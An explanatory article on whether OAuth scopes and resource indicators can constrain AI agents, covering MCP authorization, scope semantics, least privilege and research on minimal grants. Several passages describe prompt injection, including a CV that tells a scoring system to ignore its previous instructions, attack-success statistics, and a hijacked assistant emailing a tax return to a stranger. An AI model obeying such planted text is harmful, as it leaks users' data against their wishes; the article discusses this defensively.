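# Permission scopes for AI agents: whether OAuth scopes and resource indicators are enough

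## What is an OAuth scope, and what changes when an AI agent holds the token?

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. Programs usually use it for tasks such as fetching photos from an online album for a printing site or showing events from a work account in a calendar app. The program receives a token that gives it access to part of the account for a limited time. A *scope* is a short string, such as "files:read", that describes which part.

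AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone, now use OAuth too. They read mail, edit files or spend money through other services. Developers mostly give them access as they would any other app, by requesting scopes and adding a *resource indicator*, a parameter that names the server where the program will use the credential. The people who write the standards have not settled whether scopes and resource indicators can hold an agent to what its user wanted. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the OAuth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists many things that agents need and OAuth lacks. Judging that list requires knowing what OAuth does for an ordinary app.

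### Access without the password

Before OAuth, people gave an app access to their account by typing their password into it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the core standard, lists the problems with this. The app had to store the password, typically in clear text, and it got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The owner could cut off one app only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any of the apps exposed the whole account.

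OAuth gives each app its own credential instead, and divides the work among four roles:

- The *resource owner* is the person who can grant access, usually just the user.
- The *client* is the app that wants access on the user's behalf. In OAuth the word always means a program, never a customer.
- The *authorization server* checks who the user is, obtains the user's consent and issues the credential.
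- The *resource server* holds the data or performs the action, and checks the credential on every request.

One company may run both the authorization server and the resource server, or two companies may run one each. A single authorization server can issue credentials for many resource servers.

The credential is an *access token*, a string that represents a particular scope and lifetime. Some tokens are identifiers that the server looks up, while others contain the details and a signature. Clients usually cannot interpret either kind and just pass them on. The scope is a list of space-separated strings, each of which adds access. The operator of the authorization server decides which strings exist and what each one covers.

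### One request, from consent to API call

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "find the June invoice in my files and email it to my accountant, ana@example.com". The assistant needs the scope files:read to read the files at files.example.com and the scope mail:send to send the email through mail.example.com. It obtains both scopes in the same way, so explaining the process for files:read is enough.

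1. The assistant opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The link carries the assistant's identifier, the scope files:read, the server where the assistant will use the token, a return address, and a random value by which the assistant can later recognise the reply as its own.
2. The user logs in. Only the authorization server sees the password.
3. The authorization server shows a *consent screen*, which typically gives the assistant's name, a sentence such as "View your files", and a choice between allowing and denying.
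4. If the user allows it, the authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code. Hardt recommends that the code expire within ten minutes.
5. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorization server, outside the browser, and receives the access token in return.
6. The assistant calls the file service and puts the token in a header of the request:

```
GET /search?q=june+invoice HTTP/1.1
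Host: files.example.com
Authorization: Bearer k7Qz_41.xW9
```

When files.example.com receives this request, it checks that the token is genuine, unexpired, and valid for this server, and that its scope covers a search. If so, it returns the results. It returns a 401 error if the token has expired, and a 403 error, often naming the required scope, if the token's scope is insufficient.

The consent screen is the only step after login where a human decides anything, and the standard leaves most of it open. Hardt lets the authorization server ask the user or establish approval "via other means". For example, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator approve a service once, after which employees inherit the access at first login. The user also may not see the scope string. In a companion standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: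 Bearer Token Usage*, Jones and Hardt (2012) reserve scope values for programs and advise against displaying them to end-users, so each service writes its own wording. The authorization server may also grant less than the client requested, but it must then tell the client what it granted.

After that click the user can leave. The sample access tokens in both standards last an hour, and the authorization server may also issue a *refresh token*, which lets the client get new access tokens without opening the browser again.

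The word "Bearer" in the header means that whoever possesses the token can use it exactly as any other holder could, without proving possession of a secret key, much as anyone holding a cinema ticket can use it. Bearer tokens are therefore easy to use but dangerous to lose, which is why Jones and Hardt require encrypted connections. The resource server also can't learn from checking the token why the client is making the call. If a token lets the client fetch the June invoice at the user's request, it also lets the client fetch that invoice for any other reason.

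### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text. To let it act, the application around it supplies a list of *tools*, which are functions with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the values they take. The model's output may then contain a call, such as one to "read_file" with a file name as its argument. Ordinary code in the application attaches the token to the call the model chose, runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another call or a final answer. "Agent" usually means the model and the application together. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for AI systems that pursue complex goals on a user's behalf with limited direct supervision.

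The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common format for the traffic between such applications and the services they use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body under the Linux Foundation. In July 2026, Anthropic counted over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory and 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits.

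Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes the *host*, which is the AI application, from the *MCP clients* inside it and the *MCP servers* outside it. The host creates one client for each server. The client sends a "tools/list" request to get the list of tools the server offers and a "tools/call" request to use one. The host merges the tools of all connected servers into one list for the model.

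These parts map onto OAuth without much trouble. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification of 28 July 2026, assigns the roles as follows:

| OAuth role | In MCP | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | The user | The person who wants the invoice sent |
| Client | The MCP client inside the AI application | The assistant |
| Resource server | The MCP server | files.example.com and mail.example.com |
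| Authorization server | A separate service, or part of the MCP server's own host | The login and consent service behind each of them |

This mapping does not apply to every MCP server. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the specification for it covers only servers that communicate over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process on the user's machine and exchanges data directly with the application takes its credentials from its environment instead of using OAuth.

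MCP also has to connect assistants to services they have never contacted. Developers of ordinary apps have traditionally registered them with a service by hand before anyone uses them. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows an assistant whose user wants a board presentation from a company file store that is new to the assistant. The assistant sends its request without a token, and the store returns a 401 error with a pointer to a document listing the authorization servers the store trusts. The assistant fetches that document, then fetches the authorization server's own description, which contains the addresses needed for the consent step. The assistant can identify itself by a web address that hosts its description, so nobody has to register it beforehand. The usual OAuth flow then follows.

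### What an agent changes

An ordinary client makes calls that its developer wrote in advance. A calendar widget with read access, for example, fetches next week's events the same way each time. Its scope may allow much more, but a reviewer can read the code to see what the widget does.

An agent chooses its calls at run time. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a user, Alice, who on Monday asks an assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant checks her calendar, then the weather, then nearby parks. It doesn't establish until Tuesday afternoon that it needs permission to book a particular spot and write to the calendar, so Alice gets a consent request for something she last thought about the day before. Dissanayaka describes a different problem when the user consents at the start. OAuth captures consent once, and the agent may be acting on it hundreds of calls later in ways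 the user never pictured.

OAuth has never guaranteed good behaviour, because a dishonest app could always use everything its scope allowed. With an AI agent, even an honest developer can no longer predict which calls the program will make.

Agents also read text written by strangers, which exposes them to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in an email, web page or document so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A database processes commands and data separately, but a language model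 receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between the user's request and the contents of the CV. Developers can train models to favour the user's instructions and can label outside material as data, but David C expects these measures to lower the risk without removing it. If the model can call tools, an attacker could, in the worst case, do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

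*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 leading models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and control of a computer screen. Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. In 34 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2025. Unlike real attackers, the participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even a 0.5% success rate is not very reassuring, though, if an attacker can try again by sending another email.

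The remaining difference is that an agent often holds tokens for several services at once. Alice's picnic already involves a calendar, a weather service, a map and a booking system. MCP keeps the connections separate, with one client and one token per server, but the results all go into the same model context. When the model writes a call to the mail server, that context still includes the text returned by the file server. Neither server has access to the context. In the invoice task, files.example.com receives only a search and a read, and mail.example.com receives only an outgoing message.

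### The calls a faithful agent would make

The user in the invoice example may well have approved both scopes weeks ago, when first connecting the assistant to the two services. An agent that does what the user asked, and nothing else, then needs three calls:

1. At files.example.com, under files:read, it searches for the June invoice and gets back a list of file names.
2. At files.example.com, again under files:read, it opens the file that matches, say "invoice-june.pdf".
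3. At mail.example.com, under mail:send, it sends one message to ana@example.com with that file attached.

The agent can vary its steps and still be faithful to the request. If the search turns up two June invoices, the agent might open both to compare them or ask the user which one to send. Opening last year's tax return or copying in a second recipient would not be faithful. Neither scope string includes June or Ana. For each call, the relevant server checks the token and its scope, and all three calls pass.

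## What can a scope string not say?

All three calls pass because each server looks for one string in the token and finds it. A program can work out little from such a string because OAuth requires very little of it. Under Hardt's standard, a scope string may contain any printable ASCII character except a space, a double quotation mark or a backslash. The strings are case-sensitive, and their order doesn't matter. The authorization server decides the rest and should document its scopes, but Hardt sets no format for the documentation.

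The colon in "files:read" therefore has no meaning in OAuth. A service could let "files:read" cover deletion as well, or name the same permission "x7", and still comply with the standard. Large services each have their own style. *Lost in Permissions* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 apps, describes Microsoft's pattern of a resource, an operation and an optional constraint, as in "User.Read.All". Google writes its scopes as web addresses, and GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* lists a mix of forms such as "repo", "read:org" and "delete_repo".

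This was workable for ordinary apps because a developer read the documentation once, chose the strings and wrote code to match. An agent that connects to an unfamiliar service on its own has no developer to do this. A language model can read the documentation and guess what a string covers, but a guess is a weak basis for a security check.

### Three tests for a permission

A permission is *machine-interpretable* if a program can reason about it without a person to explain the name. Three questions test for this:

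1. Does the permission cover a particular call, including the values in it?
2. Which of two permissions allows more, or does neither contain the other?
3. Where may the data go?

Scopes do best on coverage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample code for a server that receives requests from agents. The code splits the token's scope at the spaces and looks for the required string in the resulting list. Applied to the invoice, the whole check comes to this:

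```
granted = token.scope.split(" ")
allowed = "mail:send" in granted
```

The sample also gives each scope a description in English, such as "Execute statistical analyses", but the check never uses it.

To predict the result, a client also needs to know which string each method requires, and some services publish this. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), every Google API has a machine-readable document that lists the scopes authorizing each method. GitHub's responses include one header listing the token's scopes and another listing the scopes that the action checks for. A program can use this information to check in advance whether a token allows the "send" method, but not whether the user agreed to send this attachment to this address.

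Comparing two permissions is harder because their names do not reliably show whether one includes the other. At GitHub, "user" includes "user:email", and a client that requests both gets a token with "user" alone, because GitHub drops any scope that another one already includes. GitHub's software therefore encodes which scopes include others, but everyone else has to look this up in the documentation. The longer name is narrower in GitHub's pair but broader in Microsoft's, where User.Read covers only the signed-in user's profile and User.Read.All covers every profile in the organisation. At Google, a program that searched the names for "send" would find gmail.send and miss gmail.compose and gmail.modify, which also allow sending.

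Scope strings don't specify where data may go. Google describes gmail.send as "Send email on your behalf", with no limit on who receives the email or what it contains. The scope files:read lets the assistant read a file but doesn't restrict what it does with the contents afterwards. Banning the assistant from passing on any file's contents wouldn't work, because the user wants it to pass on the invoice. The limit would have to specify which file may go to whom, and that involves two tokens at two servers. Data can also leave through calls that don't look like sending.

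### Operators and operands

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a call as an *operation* made up of an *operator*, which is the action or tool, and *operands*, which are the values it receives. A scope covers only the operator. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and the user has to grant that permission or give up the task. The bank never learns the amount, the recipient, or that the user wanted only one transfer.

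Suppose the user in the invoice example has 200 contacts and 1,000 files. With one recipient and one attachment per message, mail:send covers 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 messages, and the user asked for one of them. With two attachments per message, there are 499,500 possible pairs of files and nearly 100 million messages. The scope also lets the assistant write to addresses outside the contact list, paste text from a file into the body, or send the same message again tomorrow.

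Sharma and colleagues also simulated this kind of misuse by keeping a call's operator and changing its operands, such as the amount or recipient of a transfer. Every altered call passed the scope check. This was certain in advance, because the check never reads the operands. The simulation still fairly represents the attacker's position, because a hijacked agent doesn't need any permission beyond the one it already holds. Sharma and colleagues propose a replacement called PAuth, in which each server works out from the user's request which calls to expect.

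Reading has the same problem as sending. *OAuthHub* (2026) analyzed 62 apps from Google's marketplace, then inspected 11 chosen at random more closely. The inspection suggested that Google's scopes are too coarse for what the apps do, so the apps fetch raw data and filter it themselves. The evidence for closed-source apps is partial because the researchers could observe only the client's side. Likewise, an assistant that needs one invoice gets a token that opens all 1,000 files.

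### Finer strings

Hardt's grammar allows a scope as narrow as "mail:send:ana@example.com", and if a service offered it alongside "files:read:invoice-june.pdf", the two would fit the invoice task almost exactly. Sharma and colleagues argue that narrowing scopes fails as a general remedy, for three reasons.

A scope for every pairing of recipient and file takes 200,000 strings. Separate scopes for recipients and files take only 1,200, but they don't specify which file may go to which recipient. If the user asks the assistant to send the invoice to Ana and a medical report to a doctor, the four strings for that task also let the assistant send the medical report to Ana.

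Someone also has to maintain all these strings. In *On The Nature of OAuth2's Scopes* (2018), Vittorio Bertocci, then an architect at the identity company Auth0, explains that with a separate scope for each document, the authorization server would need a record of every document and who may use it, updated whenever people create, delete or reassign documents. Even mid-sized businesses can have millions of documents, and a program that makes thumbnails for a folder would need a token for each file. Bertocci points out that Unix and Windows don't attempt this even on a company network, a much simpler setting. They store each file's access rules with the file and evaluate them when someone opens it.

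The user would face the same list on the consent screen. Chen and colleagues call this "scope explosion" and give the example of a home with hundreds of devices and capabilities, where the user would have to approve thousands of scopes.

Quantities pose a different problem because they have no natural steps. A bank might define a scope called transfer_up_to_500, but a user who asks for a payment of $100 has not agreed to one of $499. Finer steps reduce the excess but require more strings, and covering every amount up to $500 to the cent takes 50,000. A limit on each transfer also does not limit the number of transfers. Chen and colleagues describe Charlie, whose research assistant downloads hundreds of papers from an academic database until the service suspects an attack and locks the account. A limit of, say, 100 papers an hour would suit both sides, but a client either has a scope or lacks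 it, and the standard has no way to attach a rate.

Some values aren't known yet when the user gives consent. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a request to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase makes the payment, but the amount depends on the balance Citi returns, so nobody can write it into a scope beforehand. The invoice has a milder version of this problem, because the user gave Ana's address but the assistant learns the file's name only from the search. The service could wait until all the values are known and then ask the user to confirm each call, but Sharma and colleagues expect users to tire of checking a stream of low-level calls and switch on automatic approval.

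So no fixed list of strings can match every task exactly, but narrower strings are still worth having. GitHub's "repo" scope gives full read and write access to public and private repositories, and GitHub advises developers to consider its newer GitHub Apps, which use fine-grained permissions instead of scopes. With Google's gmail.send scope, an agent can send mail but can't read the mailbox, as it could with gmail.modify. A scope that limited outgoing mail to the user's contacts would still allow 199 wrong recipients, but it would block mail to a stranger's address, where an attacker would most likely want the files to go.

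### The scope as an upper limit

Defenders of scopes can reply that nobody designed them to describe a task. A scope sets an upper limit on what an app may do for a user, and the resource server still decides whether to allow each call. Bertocci traces this design to the case OAuth was built for, in which LinkedIn needed a user's Gmail contacts and nothing else from the account.

Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* warns developers that "Granting a scope isn't enough", because the service also checks the user's own rights. When an app requests a document from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, OneDrive checks that the app has the scope Files.Read for this user and that the user has the right to open the document. If either check fails, the app gets a 403 error. The Auth0 post makes the same point about Mail.Read, where "Mail" means a type of resource and not a particular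 inbox. The call specifies the inbox, and the server has to check that it belongs to the user.

Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* calls the result the "least privileged intersection" of the two. Written as sets:

*calls the app can make = calls its scopes cover ∩ calls the user may make*

This is a substantial protection in a company. If an attacker hijacks a junior employee's assistant, the assistant still can't open payroll files that the employee can't open, however broad its scopes are. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes the same division, in which OAuth handles the delegation of access and the rules about what the user may do come from elsewhere.

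South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper written for the OpenID Foundation with many contributors, finds that OAuth 2.1 works well when the agent acts while the user is present and everything happens in one *trust domain*. A trust domain is a set of systems where a single authority, such as a company's login service, identifies users and grants them access. The paper's example is an assistant that queries the company's customer database, updates a project tracker and looks things up in an internal knowledge base. Every system relies on the same login service, and IT administrators manage the scopes in one place. OAuth 2.1, which MCP requires, tightens security but leaves delegation and scopes working as before, according to *Overlaying Governance*.

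Outside those conditions South expects OAuth to fall short in several ways:

- *Several organisations.* A financial adviser agent may collect data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login service can vouch for the user at all three.
- *Long tasks.* An agent that sets up a new employee's equipment and benefits may work for weeks, while access tokens tied to a user's session are short-lived.
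- *High autonomy.* The instruction to reallocate an advertising budget can turn into hundreds of calls within seconds. A request for approval on each one would train the user to click "allow" without reading.
- *Chains of agents.* When one agent passes part of a task to another, each step should narrow the permissions, and the last server needs a way to verify the whole chain.

South recommends governing highly autonomous agents with rules set in advance, such as budget limits and approved targets, instead of approving each call. This implies that a list of scopes doesn't constrain such an agent enough.

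### What the user may do and what the user asked for

The invoice task fits South's favourable case if one company runs both the file service and the mail service and the user is waiting for the result. Even then, the second check doesn't narrow the agent's access. The user owns all 1,000 files and may write to all 200 contacts, so the intersection of scopes and user rights still contains all 200,000 messages.

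Suppose one of the files contains a prompt injection, and the assistant follows it and emails last year's tax return to a stranger. Both servers find a valid token and the right scope, the file belongs to the user, and the user may send email to anyone. These checks are correct, but neither server has a record of what the user asked for. South's favourable verdict rests mostly on shared login, consistent policies and central control over consent, none of which would stop the assistant from sending the tax return.

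The protection also shrinks as the user's own rights grow. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it may disclose the salaries to everyone in the channel. The two checks cover the agent's access to the data but not who reads its answer.

Accepting the upper limit doesn't rule out adding a second, tighter one. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) takes an assistant that holds scopes to read, export, create and delete records because its organisation uses it for several kinds of work. A request to show the records from the past period justifies reading and gives no reason to export or delete. The proposed rule is that the permissions for one session may never exceed the permissions from the scopes:

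*P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)*

Here *u* is the user's request, *a* is the app, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The request can narrow the agent's authority but never widen it. Scopes still set the upper limit, and the question becomes how a server or some other program could determine what the request covers.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) distinguishes whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user wanted, which is harder to check than a scope. A system can predict whether a call will exceed a budget and confirm the prediction afterwards. It can't confirm a prediction about the user's wishes in the same way, because nobody can observe them directly and later feedback depends heavily on how things turned out. The paper favours systems that present their reading of the user's intent as an estimate with a confidence level.

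In the invoice task, a program can check the recipient exactly, because the user typed the address. If there were two June invoices, the program would have to estimate which one the user meant. Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the request is unambiguous, which favors their own proposal. Their criticism of scopes doesn't depend on that assumption, though. The request "Transfer exactly $100 to Bob" is unambiguous, but the bank's transfer scope still covers any amount to any recipient.

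## Can a program work out the smallest sufficient permission?

A scope nearly always allows more than the task needs, but some scopes exceed it by much less than others. Security engineers usually advise *least privilege*, which means giving a program the smallest permission that lets it do its job. Microsoft counts an app as overprivileged if it holds any "unused or reducible permission". A developer or administrator has time to look for these in an ordinary app. But an agent decides which calls to make while it works, so a program would have to find the agent's smallest sufficient permission within seconds.

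Microsoft's Dev Proxy already does something like this for apps. It records the calls an app makes to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, and lists the minimal permissions for them. For one call that reads the user's own profile and another that lists a user's calendars, it returns User.Read and Calendars.Read. Finding the minimal permissions requires a way to tell which of two permissions is smaller, and this can't be determined from their names.

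### Ordering scopes by what they allow

A program can ignore the names and compare the operations instead. If M(s) stands for the set of operations that a scope *s* allows, then

*s ≤ t if and only if M(s) ⊆ M(t)*

A scope *s* is no larger than a scope *t* if *t* allows everything that *s* allows. By this test, GitHub's "user:email" is smaller than "user", and a program could determine that from a table of the operations each scope allows. Two scopes that allow exactly the same operations are equivalent. If each allows something the other doesn't, neither is smaller and they are *incomparable*.

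Most tasks need more than one scope, so we also have to compare sets of scopes. A *grant* F is the set of permissions an agent holds, and its *footprint* A(F) is the set of operations those permissions allow together. A task T is also a set of operations, and F is sufficient for T if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is *minimal* if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own.

The definition doesn't promise that there is only one. Suppose files.example.com offers a scope called files:organize next to files:read, and the two allow the following:

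| Operation | files:read | files:organize |
|---|---|---|
| Search | yes | yes |
| Open a file | yes | yes |
| Read comments | yes | no |
| List earlier versions | yes | no |
| Rename a file | no | yes |
| Move a file | no | yes |

The invoice task consists of searching, opening a file and sending a message. Only mail:send allows sending, so the assistant needs that scope plus either files:read or files:organize. Each of these two grants allows five operations, including two that the other doesn't. Holding all three scopes would also be sufficient, but it isn't minimal because that footprint contains both of the others. The task therefore has two minimal sufficient grants and no smallest one. Which is preferable depends on whether someone worries more about the assistant reading old comments or moving files. A program can find both grants, but the table contains nothing that would help it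 choose between them.

### How often there is no smallest grant

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, by Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University, measures how common this is in the tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods in 517 APIs. Of the methods that require a scope, 46% accept more than one, and one accepts any of 73. Microsoft's table links 919 named permissions to Graph endpoints, the addresses that programs call, in 22,305 bindings. It lists permissions separately for apps acting for a user with a work account, for a user with a personal account, and under their own identity with no user signed in.

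There is no public record of what agents spend their time on, so Xu built the tasks from the tables. One set of Google tasks takes every method for a single type of resource, such as calendar events, that has 2 to 25 methods. Another set draws two, three or five methods at random from one API. The Graph tasks group 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts. For each task, a program looked up the scopes that allow each operation, checked every combination containing at least one scope for each operation, and kept the combinations with minimal footprints. The program did not use a language model.

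| Tasks | Number | Share with no unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, for an app with no user | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random methods from one API | 25,020 | 3.4 to 4.0% |

So a program can usually identify a single smallest grant at Google, but it can't for almost a third of the Graph tasks. Xu attributes Google's lower failure rate to its finer scopes for each service. On Graph, the choice is often between a coarse permission over a narrow area and a fine permission over a wide one.

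These rates come from tasks built from two catalogs, and real requests could produce more ties or fewer. The main Google tasks require everything that a program can do with one type of resource, which users rarely ask for. The figure for personal accounts is based on eight tasks out of 24. Xu also ran 1,500 tasks on a public collection of 1,263 other API descriptions and found no ties, because those descriptions mostly record how a program logs in and rarely how much it may do afterwards.

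A bigger limitation is that the order ignores operands, so it treats mail:send as a single operation. Xu expects finer detail to make more scopes incomparable, and so treats the amount of incomparability in the tables as a lower bound.

### Two grants that are hard to rank

BigQuery is Google's service for storing and querying large datasets. To read the metadata of a BigQuery project, a program can hold either of two scopes, and both are minimal:

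| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

If the main concern is a hijacked agent leaking data, the bigquery scope looks better, because it allows 142 methods that only read, while the read-only scope allows 504. If the concern is the agent deleting or overwriting something, the read-only scope looks better. The name "read-only" may be misleading, though. Google describes that scope to users as "View your data across Google Cloud services", but Xu counts 61 methods under it that change something. Xu infers this from each method's HTTP verb, after excluding custom methods that appear only to read, so some of the 61 may be harmless.

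In the Graph example, an app lists and creates OAuth permission grants with no user signed in. Directory.ReadWrite.All allows this and reaches 355 endpoints. DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All also allows it and reaches 11. The subset test can't rank the two permissions because at least one of those 11 endpoints is missing from the 355, even though most people would call the second permission smaller.

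Microsoft's guidance matches most people's judgment here. Its instructions for creating such a grant list DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All as the least privileged option and Directory.ReadWrite.All as a higher one. Microsoft's permissions table also gives almost every permission a *privilegeLevel* from 1 to 4, which a program could read directly, but both of these permissions are at 4. This may be because both let an agent create a permission grant, which can authorize an app to act for every user in the organization, so the worst an agent could do may be much the same under either. But a program that relied on the level would treat the permission that covers 11 endpoints as just as risky as the one that covers 355.

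Xu finds that this is the usual outcome. The level is the same for 67.4% of the incomparable pairs for work accounts, and for 74.4% of those for apps with no user. It is also the same for about 61% of the pairs from the same tasks in which one grant strictly contains the other, even though those pairs have a correct ranking. With each distinct pair counted once, the two rates for work accounts are nearly the same, at 61.9% and 62.5%. So the scale is coarse in general, not just for incomparable grants. Google publishes no such level, so Xu built one for its methods from their HTTP verbs and names, modeled on the levels in a benchmark of overprivileged agents. It tied more than 90% of the incomparable pairs.

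### Breaking the tie

A program could choose among minimal grants by measuring how much each one allows. Xu tries four measures: how many operations a grant allows, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it includes any administrative functions. At least two of the four rank the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of Google's incomparable pairs, and for 23.4% and 15.7% of the pairs in the two large Graph groups. BigQuery is one of these cases.

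For 71% to 84% of the pairs, no two measures conflict, and at least one of them almost always separates the grants. A plain rule such as "take the grant with the fewest operations" would then settle the choice without any judgment about risk. Having such a rule can matter a lot, because competing grants often differ widely in how much they allow. The grants in the Graph example reach 11 and 355 endpoints, and editing a message in Microsoft Teams has minimal grants that reach 6 and 265. Among the distinct sets of competing grants for work accounts, the widest grant allows a median of 3.6 times as much as the narrowest, and for 27.5% of those sets the factor exceeds ten.

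The vendor could also remove a tie by adding a scope that allows only what the two competing grants have in common. Both grants cover the task, so the new scope would cover it too, and it would be smaller than either. In the invoice example, it would allow only searching and opening files, which files:read and files:organize both permit. Vendors do add narrower scopes. Office 365 IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) describes AppRegistration.Create, which lets an app create new app registrations. Microsoft intends it as an alternative to the overused Application.ReadWrite.All.

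A grant with one more scope isn't always clearly broader or narrower, though. In Xu's data, Application.ReadWrite.All is a minimal grant for managing app registrations for a work account. It reaches 243 endpoints, of which 153 change something. AppRegistration.Create together with Directory.Read.All is also minimal, and it reaches 297 endpoints, of which 20 change something. Microsoft has settled this choice for agents by policy. It blocks a set of high-risk Graph permissions, including Application.ReadWrite.All, for agent identities, the accounts it provides for AI agents.

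An agent that collects scopes one at a time, as MCP recommends, could in principle end up with more access than one that plans the whole task, because sensible choices at each step may add up to an excessive grant. Xu tested this on 23,448 synthetic workflows of two to eight methods, each within a single Google API. A program that took the narrowest minimal option at every step reached the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. One that deliberately took the widest minimal option exceeded the minimum in 5.5%. At least at Google, the difficulty is therefore almost entirely in choosing the scope for each step. Xu did not run the test on Graph, where ties are far more common.

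### Language models as judges

A language model might be able to choose the smallest grant in cases that a count can't decide. Xu gave six frontier models from six companies 285 Graph tasks, each with a shuffled list of sufficient grants. Each list mixed minimal grants with strictly larger ones, all unlabeled, and the models had to pick the one that added the least authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

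That would count as nearly perfect in existing tests of whether agents choose over-powerful tools. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's chosen grant on all four measures and better on at least one. This can happen even when the chosen grant is minimal. For example, the Teams grant that reaches 265 endpoints is minimal because it lacks something allowed by the grant that reaches 6. In 18.1% of the decisions, the chosen grant allowed at least twice as much as the narrowest one on the list.

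The models seem to lack information more than judgment. In a separate test, every option was minimal and the models saw only the permissions' names, which is usually all a deployed agent has. They took the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time and the widest 20.6%. When Xu added the number of operations each grant allows, they took the narrowest 79.9% of the time. The share of picks that were worse than another option on the four measures fell from 32.3% to 12.9%. With the added information, three of the models took the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three did so in 53% to 77% of cases.

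The results probably overstate how well the models would do in deployment, because the questions were multiple-choice. A deployed agent writes its own scope request, so it can also ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist. But many of the bad picks are easy to prevent, because a program can compute the four numbers for every option and remove the beaten ones before a model or a user sees the list.

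### MiniScope

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that computes a small grant for each request and asks the user to approve it. It sits between the agent and the services and keeps the user's real credentials to itself. The agent starts with no permissions, and each request goes through these steps:

1. The agent turns the request into a plan, which is a list of calls, and submits it.
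2. MiniScope works out the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, keeping any scopes the user has already granted.
3. If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them always, for this session or once, or refuse.
4. The agent receives a session token and starts making calls. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and, if it passes, forwards it with the real credentials.

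To prepare for this, MiniScope arranges each service's scopes in a hierarchy, using the same subset test as Xu. Each scope's parent is the smallest scope that allows all the same methods and more. Google Calendar's 17 scopes form a single tree with five levels. Slack's and Dropbox's hierarchies are mostly flat, because few of their scopes contain another.

In a flat hierarchy, a program could just take the narrowest scope for each call and add them up. That doesn't always work for Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 methods appear on more than one branch of the tree, so a single scope may cover several calls more cheaply than a collection of narrow ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore state the problem as an *integer linear program*, a standard form for optimization problems in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Each scope *v* has an unknown *x(v)*, which is 1 if the grant includes the scope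 and 0 if it doesn't:

*minimize the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v*

*so that, for every call in the plan, x(v) = 1 for at least one scope v that allows it*

The solver picks the grant whose scopes allow the fewest methods in total. In the invoice example, files:read and files:organize each allow 4 methods and mail:send allows 1. Both minimal grants total 5, so the solver can return either one. If files:organize allowed one more method, the solver would return the grant with files:read, however the user felt about comments and renaming. The method count decides between sufficient grants, and the user doesn't see the one that was discarded. Xu recommends showing it in the approval prompt.

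The formula also adds up the costs of separate scopes, so it counts shared methods twice. Suppose one scope allows searching, renaming and moving, and another allows opening, renaming and moving. Together they allow four methods but cost 6. A third scope that allows those four methods plus deletion costs 5, so the program chooses it. The result isn't a minimal sufficient grant, because its footprint strictly contains that of the first two scopes. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute a different cost. One based on the combined footprint would avoid the problem.

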